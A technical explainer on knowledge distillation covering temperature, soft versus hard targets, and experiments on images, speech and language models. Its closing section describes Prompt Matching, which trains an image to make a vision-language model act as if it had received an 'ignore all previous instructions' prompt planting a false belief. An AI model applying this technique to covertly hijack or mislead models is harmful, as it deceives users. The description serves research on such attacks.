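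The soft-target gradient shrinks as 1/T², where T is the temperature, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-target loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on correct labels. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two losses. At T = 10, the soft targets would have roughly a hundredth of their intended influence.

The example with three classes shows how temperature shifts the student's priorities. The teacher's zero-mean logits are about (1.22, 0.19, −1.42). For a student with equal logits, the gradients after multiplication by T² are:

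| Temperature | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | −0.41 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| High-temperature limit | −0.41 | −0.06 | 0.47 |

The largest correction is to the most probable class at T = 1 and to the least probable class at T = 10. The correction to B also changes sign, because B's probability is below average while its logit is slightly above average.

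If both networks use the same temperature, a student that can match the teacher perfectly learns the teacher's original distribution at any finite temperature, because the softened distributions agree only when the logits agree up to a constant. Temperature matters when the match is imperfect or training stops early, because it affects which errors count most. If only the teacher uses it, the student learns the flattened distribution instead.

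#### Does the mean have to be zero?

The derivation assumes that both sets of logits have a mean of zero. Chen and colleagues argued that the two means only need to be equal at the start. The components of q − p always add up to zero, so they reasoned that training never changes the mean. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reported the opposite in image classifiers, where the sum of the student's logits moved further from zero as the temperature rose.

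The proof would hold if gradient descent moved the logits directly, but in a network it moves weights that affect many logits at once, so the changes in the logits need not add up to zero and their mean can drift. The KL divergence doesn't correct this drift, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Squared error on the logits does penalise it, so the two losses are not quite equivalent even at very high temperatures.

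### Very small probabilities

At T = 1, a student also learns little from the ratios between tiny probabilities, because the size of the gradient on a logit can't exceed the larger of the student's and the target's probabilities, however far apart the logits are. For example, the student that confuses the two handwritten 2s gives the digit 3 a probability of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶. Its logit for 3 is too low by 6.9, a large error, but the gradient on that logit is only about −10⁻⁶. At T = 5, the gradient is about −0.22 after multiplying by T².

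The same arithmetic shows why the teacher's very negative logits may be noise. The teacher usually learned from hard labels, so the gradient on an incorrect class's logit was the probability the teacher gave that class. Once that probability had fallen to 10⁻⁹, lowering the logit from −20 to −25 barely changed the loss. Raising the temperature makes the student match these logits' exact values, even if they are noise.

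A small student can learn fewer such details. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at all temperatures above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. Hinton and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ignoring the most negative logits can help a student that is much too small to learn everything the teacher knows.

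### Squared error against KL divergence

By 2021 most distillation used the KL divergence, and Kim and colleagues asked whether the older squared error on logits would do better. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained students on soft targets alone. Their smallest student reached these accuracies:

| Training target | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, no teacher | 72.68% |
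| KL divergence, T = 1 | 72.90% |
| KL divergence, T = 5 | 74.88% |
| KL divergence, T = 20 | 75.15% |
| KL divergence, high-temperature limit | 75.51% |
| Squared error on logits | 75.54% |

Squared error was also best, or tied for best, with the four other students, though it never beat the best temperature by more than about 0.3 percentage points. At T = 1, where the soft targets are not softened further, three of the five students did worse than with correct labels. This is likely because the teacher assigned nearly all the probability to one class on its own training images, so its soft targets were almost hard.

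Kim and colleagues also examined temperatures close to zero, where the rescaled gradient depends only on whether the student and the teacher have the same top class, and vanishes if they do. In ordinary training on a top-choice target, by contrast, the student's temperature stays at 1 and the loss keeps pushing the student towards certainty. Low temperatures were useful when some training labels were wrong, because matching the teacher's logits closely then produced students that performed poorly.

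The preference for squared error didn't carry over to language models. When Anshumann and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on soft targets from Llama 3, the loss was 2.75 with the KL divergence from teacher to student and 5.38 with squared error, compared with 2.81 without a teacher. The two studies aren't direct replications, since squared error can apply to logits or probabilities, and nearly everything else differed too. One plausible explanation is vocabulary size. Squared error on logits weights every class equally, which is reasonable for 100 kinds of object but puts most of the weight on irrelevant tokens when the vocabulary has 100,000.

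### When the teacher's probabilities are wrong

The discussion of noise so far assumed that the student should learn the teacher's distribution. A student that has to predict real data needs the true probabilities, which the teacher only estimates. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) separates the benefit of soft targets from the harm caused by errors in the teacher's estimates.

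A perfect teacher gives the true probability of each label. For any fixed student, the average loss over a training set is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new data, whether the targets are these probabilities or real labels, but with the probabilities the estimate varies less from one training set to another. If the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the student matches them, a real label gives a loss of 0.51, 2 or 4.32 bits, depending on which label is drawn. The soft target always gives the weighted average of these losses, 1.08 bits. In a simulation with two overlapping classes, training on the true probabilities clearly improved a linear classifier's accuracy when there were few examples, and the improvement shrank as the number of examples grew towards 500.

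For an imperfect teacher, Menon and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of this estimate is at most

(1/N) × Var[Σᵢ pᵢ ℓᵢ] + c × (average distance between p and p*)²

In this formula, N is the number of training examples, p is the teacher's distribution and p* the true one, ℓᵢ is the student's loss if the label is i, and c is a constant. More examples reduce the first term, which is variance, but not the second, which comes from the teacher's errors.

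Suppose an overconfident teacher gives the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) when the true ones are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). A student that already outputs the true probabilities should get a zero gradient, but the teacher's targets give it (−0.20, 0.17, 0.03) every time, an error with a squared length of 0.07. A single real label gives a much larger squared error on average, with a variance of 0.445. But the errors from real labels average out. With seven labels for the same input, the variance falls to 0.064, so seven or more labels give a more accurate gradient on average than the teacher does. Soft targets from a mediocre teacher can therefore help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful.

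This bias comes from relying on the teacher, so hard labels sampled from the same teacher would have it too, along with sampling noise. Whether it counts as a bias also depends on the goal. Bailey and colleagues wanted to reproduce a model's behaviour under a given prompt, so for them the teacher's distribution was correct by definition.

Morad and colleagues modelled the teacher's errors as random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of ν. Class k's contribution to the gradient noise at the minimum then has a weight of ν/pₖ² with soft targets and 1/pₖ with real labels, where pₖ is the class's true probability. Soft targets are therefore less noisy for classes with a probability greater than ν, and noisier for rarer ones. If the typical error is 0.1, ν is 0.01, and a class with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 4 with soft targets and 20 with real labels. For a class with a probability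 of 0.001, the weights are 10,000 with soft targets and 1,000 with real labels. This noise model probably makes real teachers look better than they are, because they tend to repeat the same error whenever they are given the same input.

*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) examines the bias-variance trade-off one example at a time. It splits the distillation loss into the ordinary loss on the correct label, which reduces bias, and a remainder, which reduces variance. At T = 1, the gradients of these two parts with respect to the correct class's logit are q − 1 and 1 − p, so they always have opposite signs. The remainder's gradient is larger in magnitude whenever q is greater than p, that is, when the student is more confident of the correct answer than the teacher. Zhou and colleagues called such cases "regularization samples".

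They counted regularization samples on CIFAR-100 for two teachers, one of which was trained with label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each hard label. The label-smoothed teacher was more accurate, at 76.55% against 75.61%, but its students were worse at all three temperatures tested. At T = 6, its student reached 74.46%, compared with 75.10% for the other teacher's student. The label-smoothed teacher also produced more regularization samples, 24,538 against 17,408.

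Leaving these samples out also made the students worse, so Zhou and colleagues gave them a lower weight. Zhou and colleagues assumed, based on earlier experiments, that distillation reduces variance. Menon and colleagues proved this for a teacher with the true probabilities, so their account is more firmly grounded.

### Choosing a teacher

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class it ranks as most probable. A teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0.60 and one that gives it 0.999 are equally accurate but provide very different soft targets. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) therefore treats improving a teacher's accuracy and improving its probability estimates as separate tasks.

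In a simulation where they knew the true probabilities, Menon and colleagues varied a teacher's confidence without changing its top choice, so its accuracy stayed constant. The students' accuracy still changed, and it was highest when the teacher gave the true probabilities.

They found a similar pattern in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, they trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers and used each to train an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable, as measured by loss on test images. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The size gap could also explain this, since a small student may not imitate a much larger teacher well. But students with 14 and 20 layers showed the same general trend, so the gap is less likely to be the whole explanation.

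Changing the temperature can improve a teacher's probabilities without affecting its accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. With a 32-layer teacher and a 14-layer student, Menon and colleagues found that the teacher's probabilities fitted the test labels best at T = 2, while the student was most accurate at T = 3. The quality of the teacher's probabilities was therefore a good but inexact guide to the best temperature for the student.

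Morad and colleagues tried to improve the probabilities in another way. They used the Laplace approximation to replace each trained teacher's fixed weights with a range of plausible weights, then averaged the predictions. This lowered every teacher's accuracy by about half a percentage point but improved the student in 11 of 12 pairings. In the clearest case, the teacher's accuracy fell from 75.41% to 74.83% while the student's rose from 69.36% to 72.52%. Teachers trained from the start with a distribution over their weights produced even better students, although these teachers were also more accurate than the ordinary ones.

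A teacher can also be reliable on some inputs and poor on others. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in the review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, therefore recommend varying the weight of the soft-target loss from input to input. They show that when this loss is added to the correct-label loss with weight λ, the teacher's distribution counts as λ extra labels, divided among the classes in proportion to its probabilities. With λ = 4, an example labelled "cat" has one real label and four from the teacher. That ratio may be sensible for an ambiguous photograph on which the teacher is reliable, but it gives the teacher too much influence on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

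## Evidence from training a model's weights

Hinton and colleagues tested soft targets on handwritten digits and speech, and in both cases the student performed nearly as well as its teacher. But they compared soft targets from a strong teacher with ordinary hard labels, so a better score could come from either the form of the target or the teacher's extra knowledge. Later experiments, mostly with language models, compared soft and hard targets from the same teacher.

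### Digits the student never saw

For MNIST, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and learned from all 60,000 training images. Hinton and colleagues regularised it strongly to stop it from fitting its training examples too closely, using techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also shifted the images by up to two pixels in any direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images.

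A smaller network, with 800 units in each of two layers, made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone. When it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. That closed 91% of the gap to the teacher, even though its training data contained no shifted images.

The small network that made 146 errors was trained without regularisation or shifted images, so any method that reduces overfitting might have produced some of the improvement. A fairer baseline would be a small network trained on hard labels with dropout and shifted images, but the paper doesn't include one.

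Regularisation is a much less plausible explanation for the next experiment, in which the student's training images contained no 3s. This student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it recognised 87% of the 3s without ever having seen one. Its main problem was that the bias for 3, a constant added to the logit for 3 on every image, was too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, with only 14 on 3s, or 98.6% of them correct. Hinton and colleagues chose the value that worked best on the test set, so the figure is slightly optimistic. But since a single constant can't describe the shape of a 3, the student must have learned the shape from the soft targets for other digits, such as a 2 or an 8 that looks a little like a 3.

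A student that knows the other nine digits might also identify a 3 by elimination. Training on only 7s and 8s largely rules this out, because eight digits are then missing. The student's error rate was 47.3% at first, and lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced it to 13.2%. About four fifths of the test images show one of the missing digits, so even if every error was on those images, the student recognised more than 80% of them. Hard labels for 7s and 8s couldn't have taught it which shape is a 0 and which is a 4.

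### Speech with 3% of the data

The speech network was a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search. It had 85 million parameters and assigned each short slice of audio, called a frame, to one of 14,000 classes of speech sound. The full training set had about 2,000 hours of English, or 700 million examples. Hinton and colleagues then trained the same network on 3% of the data.

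| Training | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets, all the data | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| Hard targets, 3% of the data | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| Soft targets, 3% of the data | 65.4% | 57.0% |

When trained on 3% of the data with hard targets, the network overfitted badly. Its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so the experimenters stopped training at the peak. With soft targets and the same 3% of the data, its test accuracy settled at 57.0% without early stopping, which recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by discarding the other 97%.

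But the teacher had learned from all the data, so its soft targets for the 20 million remaining examples also reflected the other 97% of the recordings. The experiment is good evidence that soft targets can pass on what a teacher has learned, but it doesn't show that 3% of the recordings is enough to learn the task. It also had no student trained on hard labels chosen by the same teacher, so it doesn't show how much of the 12.5-point gain depended on having the full distribution.

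In another speech experiment, the teacher and student trained on the same data. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of the network from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions, which raised frame accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%. The word error rate fell from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the student. These gains are much smaller than the gain in the experiment with 3% of the data, which fits the theory that soft targets matter most when examples are scarce.

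### Is it only label smoothing?

Soft targets might help mainly by keeping the student from becoming too certain, whatever other information they carry. Label smoothing also does this, without a teacher. In 2019, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton studied when label smoothing helps. A year later, Yuan and colleagues and Tang and colleagues (not the Tang who wrote the 2015 paper on recurrent networks) linked it to distillation. Fang and colleagues summarise the resulting view that distillation acts partly like label smoothing that adapts to each example, improves calibration (the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy), and rescales the gradients according to the teacher's confidence. They see these effects as complementing the information about similar classes that Hinton's group emphasised.

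The missing-digit result is a strong argument that smoothing isn't the whole explanation. A smoothed label for a 7 gives 0 and 4 the same probability whatever the image looks like, so it can't teach a student to tell them apart. Zhao and Zhu also cite Han and colleagues, who challenged the smoothing view in 2023 on the grounds that distillation makes networks easier to interpret than label smoothing does.

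Anshumann and colleagues tried a partial form of smoothing on their 300-million-parameter language model. They kept the teacher's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. The student was very well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but its loss was 2.85, worse than the 2.81 with hard targets. Its average benchmark score was 41.2, slightly better than the 40.4 with hard targets but below the 42.9 with the ghost token. Smoothing may bring a small benefit, but good calibration alone doesn't reproduce the effect of the teacher's probabilities.

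#### Soft labels without the details of each image

Kimchi Shoshani, Gabay and Hoshen (2026), in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB*, looked for substitutes for soft labels that take less data to send. They wanted to send a classification task over a very slow connection, such as an underwater link, to a device that already stores a large collection of unlabelled images. A server trains a teacher on the new task, uses it to label the stored images, and sends only the labels. The device then trains its own network on the labelled images.

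The method works well with hard labels, which give only the teacher's top choice. In one test, the student had to recognise 200 bird species, and the device stored 14.2 million general images. The server sent labels for the 1% of images that best fitted the task according to the teacher's logits. The student reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the teacher, and the message took up less than a megabyte. Soft labels for the same images, at two bytes per probability, would need about 57 megabytes before compression.

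Kimchi Shoshani and colleagues tried two ways to get some of the benefit of soft labels without this drawback. They averaged the teacher's distributions over all images with the same hard label and used the average as the target for each of those images. They also fitted a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities, to each class and drew a random soft label from it for each image. Neither method beat plain hard labels.

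This isn't evidence against real soft labels, which they described as typically more effective but too large to send. The substitutes left out the teacher's information about each individual image. An average label can indicate that sparrows resemble finches, but not that one particular sparrow looks like a finch. The Dirichlet labels vary from image to image, but only at random. The selection of images may have further reduced the possible benefit, because it favoured images that were easy for the teacher to classify, and soft labels for those are closer to hard ones.

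### Two classes and very small networks

Distillation helps even when there are only two classes. The digit example suggests that soft targets work by ranking the wrong answers, but with two classes there is only one wrong answer and nothing to rank. Zhao and Zhu cite the two-class result, from 2020 work by Müller and colleagues, as evidence that similarities between classes are not vital.

The objection is sound, but it applies only to that explanation. Even with two classes, a soft target shows how close an example is to the decision boundary. A probability of 0.55 puts it near the boundary and 0.99 puts it far away, but the hard label is the same for both. In Behrens and Zdeborová's linear model, a soft target gave an exact equation for the teacher's weights, while a hard label gave only the sign of a sum.

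Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, studied two-class classification with very small students. The task was to classify MNIST digits by whether they were greater than 4. The teacher had one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and the students had between 4 and 8. An easier version of the task left out the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, some of which are easily confused.

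| Task | Neurons in the student | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier version | 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% |
| Easier version | 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% |
| All digits | 8 | 95.77% | 96.58% |
| All digits | 4 | 88.84% | 95.62% |

The advantage of soft labels was under one percentage point with 8 neurons but almost seven percentage points with 4 neurons and all the digits. Making the task harder lowered the smallest student's score by more than four points with hard labels but only 0.2 points with soft ones.

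Their theory links this to how far the weights have to move. With a hard label, the logit keeps growing, which moves the weights further and further from their starting values. A soft label gives the logit a finite target, which the network can reach with smaller changes to its weights. The proofs rely on the weights staying near their starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear model. If the weights have to move further, this approximation requires a wider network.

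Let γ be the margin, a measure of how cleanly the two classes separate, and ε the permitted share of errors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of neurons that guarantees success is

soft labels: 1 / (γ²ε)

hard labels: 1 / γ⁴

If γ and ε are both 0.01, this gives a million neurons for soft labels and a hundred million for hard ones. The ratio of the soft-label count to the hard-label count is γ²/ε, so soft labels need fewer neurons when the classes are hard enough to separate that γ² is smaller than ε. If the classes separate easily and the permitted error is tiny, hard labels need fewer.

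Both formulas give a number of neurons that is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the experiments succeeded with 4 to 8. A better proof for hard labels could therefore narrow the gap. The theorem also covers only errors on the training examples. Its soft labels come from an idealised teacher of infinite width that never gives either class a probability above 0.73. Real teachers often give one class a probability close to 1, and their larger logits weaken the distance argument.

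### A teacher's text or its whole distribution

Developers of language models can train a student on text written by a teacher, which provides sampled hard targets, or they can also record the teacher's distribution at every position and use it as a soft target. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) presents the first method as a sampled version of the second, since both have the same expected loss.

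Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, compared soft and hard targets using limited text and small students. Their hard targets were tokens sampled from the teacher, which avoids the main confound in the speech experiment. They also trained students on a mixture of both losses. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks, and the first column gives each model's size in billions of parameters.

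| Teacher and student | Tasks | Hard | Soft | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 to 1 | General reasoning | 16.42 | 23.25 | 26.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 3 | General reasoning | 52.45 | 51.87 | 55.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 to 1.5 | Mathematics | 52.41 | 53.46 | 55.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 to 1.3 | Programming | 44.66 | 46.76 | 47.89 |

Soft targets did better than hard targets in three of the four pairs and slightly worse in the other. The large difference for Llama calls for some caution because two of its four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, mostly with four options. The student trained on hard targets scored 22.5% and 24.0% on them, about what guessing would give. Soft targets raised these scores to about 33%, but some of that gain may reflect learning to answer in the expected form. In the other pairs, where the students scored well above chance, the results for the two kinds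 of target were within about two points of each other.

The best mixture also adds a term to the hard-target loss, but a plain weighted sum of the two losses beat both pure methods on the first two pairs, with 24.23 for Llama and 53.56 for Qwen2.5. It's surprising that adding hard targets helps, since a sampled token contains no information that the full distribution lacks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to how the student behaves when it continues from its own tokens instead of the teacher's. They measured how far the student's distributions were from the teacher's in both situations and called the difference between the two measurements exposure bias. Adding hard targets made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but reduced exposure bias by more than enough to compensate.

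They distinguish two kinds of position in a text. At a "bridge", the next token has to be exactly right, because a minus sign in place of a plus can ruin a calculation. At a "garden", several tokens would do, such as "great" or "excellent". Hard targets make the student more decisive, which is useful at bridges, while soft targets preserve variety at gardens. Consistent with this, the students' entropy was lowest with hard targets, highest with soft targets and in between with the mixture. Giving hard targets more weight where the teacher was confident also produced higher average scores than a fixed mixture, and reversing this rule hurt performance.

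This explanation depends on training being limited. A sampled hard target has the same expected gradient as the soft target, so it can't make a student more decisive on average if each context appears many times. But long contexts rarely repeat, and a student that sees one sampled token after a context can become overconfident in that token. The sampling noise, a drawback in earlier theory, may therefore help when a single wrong token can cause failure, but it's less useful when the aim is to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

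### Students that don't copy their teachers closely

Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that students often match their teachers poorly, even though the loss rewards matching. Anshumann and colleagues measured the match in language models using speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model propose tokens that a large one accepts or rejects. The teacher accepted 59.95% of the tokens proposed by a student trained on ordinary text, and 62.02% of those proposed by a student trained on complete soft targets. For a larger student with 3 billion parameters, soft targets raised the acceptance rate from 71.1% to 73.4%.

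Soft targets therefore made these students only slightly more like their teachers, and more than a quarter of the proposals still failed. This is evidence against the view that distillation helps by making the student a faithful copy of the teacher. The results of Wang and colleagues are also evidence against it, since their better students matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text.

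However, soft targets can move a student in a better direction than hard ones would even if it never closely matches its teacher. The student may be too small to reproduce the teacher, or training may stop long before it does. On MNIST, a student that made only seven more errors than its teacher had clearly learned something valuable, however different their probabilities were. Low fidelity matters more when the goal is to imitate the teacher's behaviour than when it is to score well on a task.

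### More text or better targets?

During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge collection of ordinary text, and the hard target is the token that the human writer used. Comparing soft and hard targets here differs from comparing them on a teacher's text, because these hard targets contain no errors from a teacher.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The 24 teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The students' loss was a weighted sum of the hard-target and soft-target losses. A baseline student was trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

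The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Soft targets reduced it by up to 4.3% on text like the training data and by up to 8.9% on other kinds of text. Lu and Liu picked the best weight separately for each measure, so these figures are somewhat optimistic, but the same patterns appeared with a single weight for all measures.

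Of the teachers trained on only 10 billion tokens, the two smallest made the student worse on every measure. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one of the student's own size improved benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while the strongest, with 8 billion parameters, improved it by 2.8%. Training on soft targets alone was generally worse than training on a mixture of soft and hard targets. The best weight on the soft targets was 0.2 for the weakest teachers and usually 0.8 for stronger ones on the perplexity measures, which agrees with Menon and colleagues' result that a teacher's errors don't average out.

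One teacher had the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random seed and its sample of 50 billion tokens. Its soft targets still reduced the student's perplexity by 1.0% on familiar text and 3.5% on other text. But because the samples differed, these soft targets, like those in the speech experiment, carried some information from data outside the student's own sample.

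The comparison also changes if it includes the computation used to train the teacher. Training that teacher and then the student takes at least as much computation as training one model on 100 billion tokens. Lu and Liu trained such a model on hard targets alone, and its perplexity on familiar text was 11.2, compared with 12.05 for the distilled student. A developer with plenty of text and no existing teacher would therefore do better to train one model for longer. Soft targets make more sense when a teacher already exists or text is scarce.

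Anshumann and colleagues found that the advantage in loss can disappear with enough text. The table gives the language modelling loss, with the average benchmark score in brackets.

| Student and amount of text | Hard targets | 12 sampled tokens per position | Full soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2.81 (40.4) | 2.75 (43.0) | 2.75 (42.1) |
| 300 million parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.48 (45.0) | 2.48 (46.2) | 2.48 (46.2) |
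| 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.37 (55.6) | 2.35 (57.5) | 2.34 (57.5) |

Training the small student on ten times as much text removed the difference in loss but not the difference in benchmark scores. The larger student still had a lower loss with soft targets after 100 billion tokens. It was trained on less text relative to its size, so this is consistent with soft targets helping most when data are limited, but it also had a different teacher.

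#### The cost of a complete distribution

These comparisons hold the amount of text constant, but not the computation. On the same hardware, the 300-million-parameter student processed text 2.9 times as fast with hard targets as with full soft targets, because soft targets required running the much larger teacher alongside it. With 12 sampled tokens per position, computed and stored in advance, training was 2.6 times as fast as with the full distribution. The teacher has to run once to produce the samples, but developers can reuse them for several students. A modest sample of the teacher's distribution thus gives most of the benefit and is only slightly slower to train on than hard targets.

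In another lightweight method, Anshumann and colleagues kept the teacher's top K probabilities and assigned all the remaining probability to the actual next token in the text. With K = 1 the loss was 2.81, no better than with ordinary hard targets. It fell to 2.78 with K = 5 and to 2.75 with K = 100, the same as with random sampling. The method avoids much of the harm from truncating the distribution because rare tokens still appear in the targets when they occur in the text.

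Plain top-K targets gave the highest loss, but their effect on benchmarks was less clear. When the 3-billion-parameter student learned from only the top 12 tokens, its loss was 2.50, well above the 2.37 with hard targets, but its average benchmark score was a point higher, at 56.6. Overconfidence increases the loss directly, while many benchmark scores depend only on which answer the model ranks first.

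*Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compresses soft labels by replacing groups of numbers with entries from a small codebook. Language models learned significantly better when the method first discarded all but the teacher's top 20 logits. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because a codebook has limited capacity, and using that capacity for 20 relevant tokens may preserve more useful information than spreading it over the whole vocabulary.

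### Distillation on the student's own text

A teacher can provide soft targets for text it didn't write. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and the teacher provides its distribution at every position. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) explains that this reduces the mismatch between training and use, because the student learns from contexts it produces, but that generating new text throughout training takes a lot of compute. The student's own tokens include its mistakes, so the targets have to come from the teacher, either as a distribution or as a token sampled from one.

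The gains can be large. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) describes a test on school mathematics problems with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion. The student reached 30.7% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% with a new variant of on-policy distillation. Earlier distillation methods, including standard on-policy distillation, also beat fine-tuning, but were up to 6.3 points behind the new variant. Fine-tuning and distillation differed in both the text and the targets, however, so it isn't clear how much of the 9.2-point gain came from soft targets.

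Other work from 2026 suggests that the choice of text can matter a great deal even when all the targets are soft. Wang and colleagues found that their mixture of hard and soft targets on fixed text scored 1.43% higher than on-policy distillation with the Qwen2.5 pair, using about a tenth of the training resources. The mixture also gave better results than soft targets alone on the student's own text, so it can be combined with on-policy distillation.

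*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compares standard on-policy distillation with a second version, in which the student writes all its text before training begins. The second version was more accurate in 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student, by up to 13.6%, and trained up to 11.4 times as fast. The paper attributes this to the way a student's text can drift away from anything the teacher would write, especially in long replies. The teacher still produces a full distribution at every position, but the distribution becomes less useful as guidance. The second version trains on shorter contexts, where less drift has built up.

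## How an image is trained to imitate a text prompt

Bailey and colleagues' method, Prompt Matching, trains the pixels of a single image and freezes all the model's weights, whereas the students described so far learned by changing their weights. The teacher and the student are the same vision-language model, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The teacher receives a text prompt followed by a user's question. The student receives the question and the trained image, which has to make up for the missing prompt.

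Context distillation trains a model to behave without some text as it would with that text in its context. It usually updates the model's weights, whereas Prompt Matching trains the image.

### The objective

Write s for the prompt, c for a question, I for an ordinary picture and x for the image in training. The teacher receives I, s and c and produces a reply. At position t of that reply, the two distributions over the next token are

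teacher: pₜ = model(I, s + c, reply so far)

student: qₜ = model(x, c, same reply so far)

and training looks for the image that minimises

L(x) = Σ over questions Σ over positions H(pₜ, qₜ)

Teacher forcing gives both sides the same earlier tokens, and pₜ stays constant because the teacher is frozen too.

Prompt Matching is a special case of what Bailey and colleagues call Behaviour Matching, where a behaviour is any rule that assigns a series of logits to each question. The rule can be a fixed text, with probability 1 on one token at each position, or a model's output. Soft and hard targets therefore use the same objective and differ only in pₜ.

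The sum over questions keeps the image from being fitted to a single answer. Most of the questions came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions written by an OpenAI model, and were not chosen with the prompt in mind. An image that makes the model respond to all of them as it would under the prompt may also have that effect on questions outside the collection.

A more direct method would be to move the image's vectors towards the prompt's, since a vision-language model converts both images and text into vectors before its language model processes them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023 but couldn't get the vectors close enough to meaningfully affect the model's behaviour. They attributed the failure to the "modality gap", the tendency of image and text vectors to lie in separate regions, and Bailey and colleagues found the same in informal experiments. Matching outputs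 avoids the problem because two inputs with very different vectors can still lead to the same replies.

### From q − p to the pixels

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at one position is q − p, exactly as when weights are trained. To get from there to the pixels, backpropagation needs to know how each logit responds to each pixel value. For pixel value xᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σ over questions Σ over positions Σᵥ (qᵥ − pᵥ) × ∂zᵥ/∂xᵢ

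where v runs over the vocabulary and zᵥ is the student's logit for token v.

As an invented example, suppose that at some position the student gives "Paris" .99 and "Rome" .01, while the teacher gives them .19 and .81. Suppose also that raising a certain pixel value by one small unit lowers the logit for "Paris" by 0.2 and raises the logit for "Rome" by 0.3. The position's contribution to the gradient is then

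0.80 × (−0.2) + (−0.80) × 0.3 = −0.40

The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the pixel value, which makes "Rome" more likely.

On the way to the pixels, the signal passes through the final hidden vector h. Each logit is the product of h and a fixed token vector wᵥ, so

∂H/∂h = Σᵥ qᵥwᵥ − Σᵥ pᵥwᵥ

This is the student's average token vector minus the teacher's. Backpropagation then continues through the layers of the language model and the image encoder, and none of these later steps depends on the target. With a hard target, the only difference is that the vector of a single token replaces the teacher's average.

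Training starts from the same picture I that the teacher receives, so at first the teacher and student differ only in the prompt. The soft gradient q − p at each position is therefore initially the prompt's effect on the distribution with the sign reversed, and it is zero wherever the prompt has no effect. A top-choice target gives a non-zero gradient even there, because it pushes the model to become more certain of what it would have written anyway.

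This version of LLaVA has about 86,000 weights for every adjustable colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image. All the questions share these colour values, so gradients that agree across many questions accumulate, while those in unrelated directions mostly cancel. The noise from sampled targets should therefore shrink relative to the signal as the number of questions grows, but a consistent push towards greater certainty would not.

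### When the text stays the same

Bailey and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and remember that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome, next to the Colosseum. They thought it was hard to write a large set of questions and answers defining this behaviour, and much easier to describe it in a prompt and have the model produce the targets.

They trained on the teacher's logits rather than on text decoded from them, because the text would provide "insufficient information to learn a prompt-matching image". For example, when asked for the capital of the United States, the model gives the same answer with or without the sentence about the Eiffel Tower. They supported this argument with Hinton and colleagues' claim about the information in soft targets.

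An invented example with three possible outputs shows how the probabilities can reveal a prompt that the text does not. Suppose the model's distribution is

without the prompt: q = (0.97, 0.02, 0.01)

with the prompt: p = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08)

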